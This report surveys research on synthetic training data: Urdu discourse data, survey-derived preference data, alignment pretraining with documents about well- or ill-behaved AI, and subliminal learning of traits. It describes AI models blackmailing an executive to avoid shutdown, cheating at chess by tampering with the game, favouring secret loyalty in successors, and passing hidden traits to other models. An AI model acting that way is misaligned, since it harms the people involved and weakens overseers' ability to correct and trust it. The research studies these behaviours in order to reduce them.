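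Kulynych and colleagues add that such methods cover only some estimates, mainly averages, quantiles and certain regressions. But training an assistant requires judgments about thousands of particular answers. Developers who know that simulated approval is 12 points too high on average still can't tell which of those judgments are wrong.

### Generated text in Urdu

Some groups are missing from training data because their language is missing. Urdu, for example, has more than 200 million speakers but few labeled data sets. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (Mahmood, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make up for this shortage. The task was to recognize how two pieces of text are related, such as whether the second gives a cause, a contrast or an example.

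The researchers gave four language models English examples of 13 relations and had them write new pairs in Urdu. For comparison, they collected real pairs from Urdu newspapers and Wikipedia. Two models labeled these pairs, and Urdu speakers reviewed the ones the models agreed on. The researchers then trained five multilingual classifiers and tested them on 2,763 other real pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent. Always choosing the most common relation would score 28.8.

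| Classifier | English data only | 6,421 synthetic | 69,395 synthetic | 6,421 human-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 35.9 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 64.1 |
| MuRIL | 25.6 | 32.6 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| mDeBERTa-v3 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 67.2 |
| Glot500 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 62.7 |
| XLM-R | 42.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 68.2 |

With equal amounts of data, four of the five classifiers scored 24 to 28 points higher when trained on the human-checked pairs than on synthetic data. The fifth, MuRIL, did poorly with either kind. Using nearly 11 times as much synthetic data added only 2 to 3 points for the other four. Still, every classifier did better when trained on the full synthetic Urdu set than on human-labeled English.

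The gap does not measure the value of human judgment alone. Language models had proposed the labels in the human-checked set too, and its texts came from the same sources as the test. The synthetic set also had a different mix of relations, including 3,242 examples of "manner", which never occurs in the test. Real text from the test's sources may therefore explain much of the human-checked set's advantage. With XLM-R, the synthetic pairs did better on three of the less common relations, although accuracy on those stayed low.

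A developer who tested the method in English and then applied it to Urdu would have expected far too much. In English, all five classifiers did better when trained on the combined synthetic set than on human-labeled data (76 versus 54 percent for XLM-R), but the synthetic set was about four times as large. The generators may also have seen the English test material, a well-known collection of newspaper text, during their own training.

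### Preferences written from survey answers

The most direct test of simulated preferences would be to train an assistant on them and ask members of the simulated group whether they prefer the result. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this with PLURAL. They started from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries and chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

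For each person, a language model received a profile and the person's answers to related questions, such as how important they found family, work and leisure. It then wrote a realistic dilemma and two responses, one that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. A second step expanded both responses into the style of an assistant. The model has less to invent here than when it simulates a judge, because a real person supplied the values and the model added only the situation and the wording.

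The generated responses preserved most, but not all, of the difference in values between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89 percent of the time using the original survey answers and 78 percent of the time using the generated responses.

They then used DPO to train a separate assistant for each of the five countries. Another language model scored the assistants' responses to new dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with figures from a different survey. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7 percent compared with strong alternatives. However, the survey figures came from middle managers, who may not share the values of the rest of their country.

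Finally, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared responses from the new assistants with those from other models and judged the new ones more typical of their country's values. This is evidence from the people concerned, but it does not show that they preferred the new responses. A Muslim in India or an atheist in Brazil could recognize a response as typical of the country and still not want it. The researchers also used the 36 dilemmas on which the assistants' scores differed most, so the test does not show how much difference users would notice in ordinary conversations.

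PLURAL contains about 500,000 comparisons, or about 250 for each person whose answers they are based on. A minority that makes up 5 percent of a country would have about 1,250 comparisons, all based on the answers of five people. The researchers used only English to separate values from language, so it is uncertain how well the training would carry over to Hindi or Japanese. The other two assistants were for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but nobody from either country judged them because the recruitment platform had too few participants there.

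## Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining

The web text that language models learn from includes novels in which computers turn on their makers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. There seem to be fewer stories in which an AI has the chance to do harm and declines, so this kind of conduct is probably underrepresented in the training data.

Some researchers suspect that models learn how an AI usually behaves from text about AI, then behave that way when a prompt tells them that they are an AI assistant. They call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model learns in this way to act against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If these researchers are right, developers could improve a model's conduct by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data, the text it learns from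 before anyone trains it as an assistant. Researchers call this alignment pretraining.

### One percent of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Four main versions differed in what they read about AI:

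- The unfiltered model read the text as it was.
- The filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the data.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1 percent of the total.
- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus the same amount about aligned AI.

To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, read texts on AI safety and write 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

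For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents took the form of news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which used about 2.2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. For the models in the last two rows, the researchers added only about a tenth as much synthetic text, at the very end of pretraining.

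| Pretraining text | Before, matched questions | Before, unmatched | After, matched | After, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Misaligned AI added late | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AI added late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

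Documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on the matched questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the others. Removing text about AI helped much less. Most of the advantage remained after post-training, even when the documents were added late in pretraining, so a developer could train an existing model on them without starting again.

Adding the aligned documents slightly reduced the model's abilities. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when the researchers included the documents throughout pretraining, and to 47 percent when they added them late. One of the largest drops was on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 66 to 55 percent. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. However, a model trained on filtered text plus the aligned documents still scored 66 percent. The researchers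 trained each version only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000, so they could not tell how much scores vary between training runs.

### What the questions measure

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45 percent is close to half, and this model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Its score may therefore reflect inconsistent answers more than a preference for misaligned actions. The aligned documents gave the model an answer, and thousands of them described nearly the same situation as the question.

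The unmatched questions are a better test, since no document was written to match them. But the same language model wrote them in the same format about the same kinds of risk. Tice and colleagues got much worse results when they instead used two sets of fictional stories about virtuous AI characters, and they suggest the main reason may be that the aligned documents were more similar to the questions. The aligned documents also had little effect on a general personality test, so what the model learned from them was fairly specific.

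Choosing a written option is also easier than behaving well. A model can learn which of two actions a well-behaved AI would take in a story and still act differently when using software on someone's behalf. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test this realistically.

The results for misaligned documents cast the most doubt on a simple version of the hypothesis, that models just imitate the AI they have read about. After post-training, the model that saw these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered baseline. The hypothesis predicts a rate above the baseline, as happened when the documents came late (43 percent). Early exposure to bad conduct may help a model recognize it, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. With one run per version, the result could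 also be due to chance.

### From written choices to chats and agents

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated the experiment with three versions of a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, one on the same number of misaligned documents, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training.

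On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. On five of seven tests of chat behavior, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned version did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither set of documents. In agentic tests, where the model acts through software over many steps, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

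These results suggest that the documents helped mainly by making the model familiar with the topic of AI misconduct, however their stories ended. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such documents teach a model to notice when it is being tested, which would improve its scores without changing how it behaves the rest of the time. However, OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, and a commercial model would normally have safety training as well.

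Anthropic has reported better results with a different kind of document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. They then tested the models in a fictional company where emails revealed that an executive planning to shut the AI down was having an affair. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of them was about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards.

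No experiment shows why Anthropic's documents worked better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents explain the reasons for good conduct, and its later training rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's later training rewarded correct solutions. In related experiments, however, Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons matter. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

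A much smaller set of conversations, in which people ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misconduct to about 1 percent. It also gave better results on a broader audit than the examples that resembled the test, which is the opposite of what Tice and colleagues found with fiction. Anthropic's models are far more capable than theirs, which may help them apply a principle in a new setting.

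In a separate study, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the rules they should follow and then on examples of good conduct. These models misbehaved less in agentic tests than models trained on the examples alone, at every amount tested from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Anthropic designed both the training and the tests, and it acknowledges that good scores do not rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

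### A few contrary examples

Even if documents instill a motive, later training can override it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on as many tokens about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflict, the first group followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time.

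The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the charter to save money. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. So few examples could have this effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, and only the 164 showed which motive to act on in that stage. Later training of a commercial model may well include a few such examples, for instance when a task rewards cutting corners.

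The documents also taught rules poorly when no later example illustrated them. In one experiment, the charter had seven clauses, and the later examples covered only five. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model, but only from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. These results give only modest support to developers' hope that documents will cover situations nobody thought to demonstrate.

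### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers usually have a language model write the documents, and its text can influence another model in ways that a reader cannot see. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
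3. Train a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names the owl. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that had a strong preference for cats. The student named the cat 87 percent of the time when training could change its weights in only a very restricted way, and 3 percent when training could change all of them freely. They chose the training speed that gave the strongest effect in each case, so these are high estimates.

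Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing its parameters by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's answers to number prompts depend on its parameters. The teacher's answers then shift by about Jd. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those answers, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

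d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

This can never be negative, so imitating the numbers moves the student toward the teacher if it moves the student at all. The same parameters also affect what the model writes about animals. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measures how much the starting point matters in small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. It compares each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The first column of figures shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control was. The second shows the typical rise in that probability among those students.

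| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

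Traits can therefore pass between different models, but much more weakly. In Pythia, part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Random lists that matched only those frequencies kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. In OLMo they kept 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers must have mattered more there.

The advantage of a shared base model was less consistent when the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

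### When does it happen?

Other researchers have questioned how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared when training could change all of a model's weights. With LoRA, which trains a few added parameters instead, it appeared only at certain settings. Feng and colleagues showed that much of this pattern came from using the same training speed at every setting. When they adjusted the speed, the effect was strongest with the fewest added parameters and declined steadily as their number grew. They also found that training all the weights takes far more data to produce the effect. Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model without LoRA, so the title of the paper by Nief and colleagues overstates LoRA's role.

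Their finding that a trait's appearance can depend on context is harder to dismiss. One student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as training. Without that instruction, it did so 13 percent of the time, close to an untrained model's 9 percent. A developer who tested the model under only one instruction could easily miss a trait that appears under another.

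More serious traits than a fondness for wolves can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model that cheated at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number lists it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model and at most 7 percent for students whose teachers did not cheat. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for men's names, although the training data contained no names or French.

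Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that broader misconduct, such as giving harmful advice, also passes to students that start from the same model. The choice of training data affected how much misconduct the students acquired, while the teacher determined which kinds of task it appeared in most. An aligned teacher could also reverse the misconduct.

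Subliminal learning probably explains little of the main result in *Alignment Pretraining*, because models from several other families wrote its synthetic documents and transfer between families is weak. It could explain more of Anthropic's results, because Claude models wrote much of the text that trained other Claude models. To produce the examples with moral reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the writing model an extra instruction about its values, then removed that instruction before training. An experiment on subliminal learning has the same design. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from features of the text other than its stated reasons, and such features could also transmit an unwanted trait.

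Reading the documents would not reveal such a trait, just as people may not see the traces that a classifier can use in synthetic photographs. A developer can test for a trait by training a second student on text from a version of the teacher without it, as Dubiński and colleagues did, but only if the developer already suspects that trait.

### No population to restore

No survey can establish what share of documents about AI should show it behaving well. A developer could count how often it does so in existing text and preserve that share, but this would reproduce the unfiltered model, whose answers Tice and colleagues wanted to change. In multiple imputation, by contrast, the missing answers exist. Each of the 900 people who didn't answer the hospital poll either trusted the hospital or did not, and interviewers could have found out. Even simulated human preferences represent real people,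 who can object that a simulation gets them wrong.

The developer therefore has to choose a target. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-purpose models and says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used similar documents to instill values that concern animals. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the same method produced either a model that followed a fair-minded charter or one that maximized profit, depending only on the documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to instill bad values, and that nobody has settled which values are best. Collecting more data cannot settle that question either, so calling a set of such documents "balanced" is a value judgment.

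Part of the problem does resemble ordinary underrepresentation. People will use a model in a real population of situations, and training can cover some of them badly. Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, although people also used the model as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to the same requests, along with more varied instructions, made behavior in agentic tests improve faster. A developer can measure how well the training situations match the ones in which people use the model, but no data set of situations contains the right way to act in them.

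Asking a model whether it has reached its target is a poor way to find out, because the target concerns how the model behaves. In chat, the two charter models that Baines and colleagues trained knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often. They differed only when following the charter cost money, in which case one usually obeyed it and the other usually broke it.
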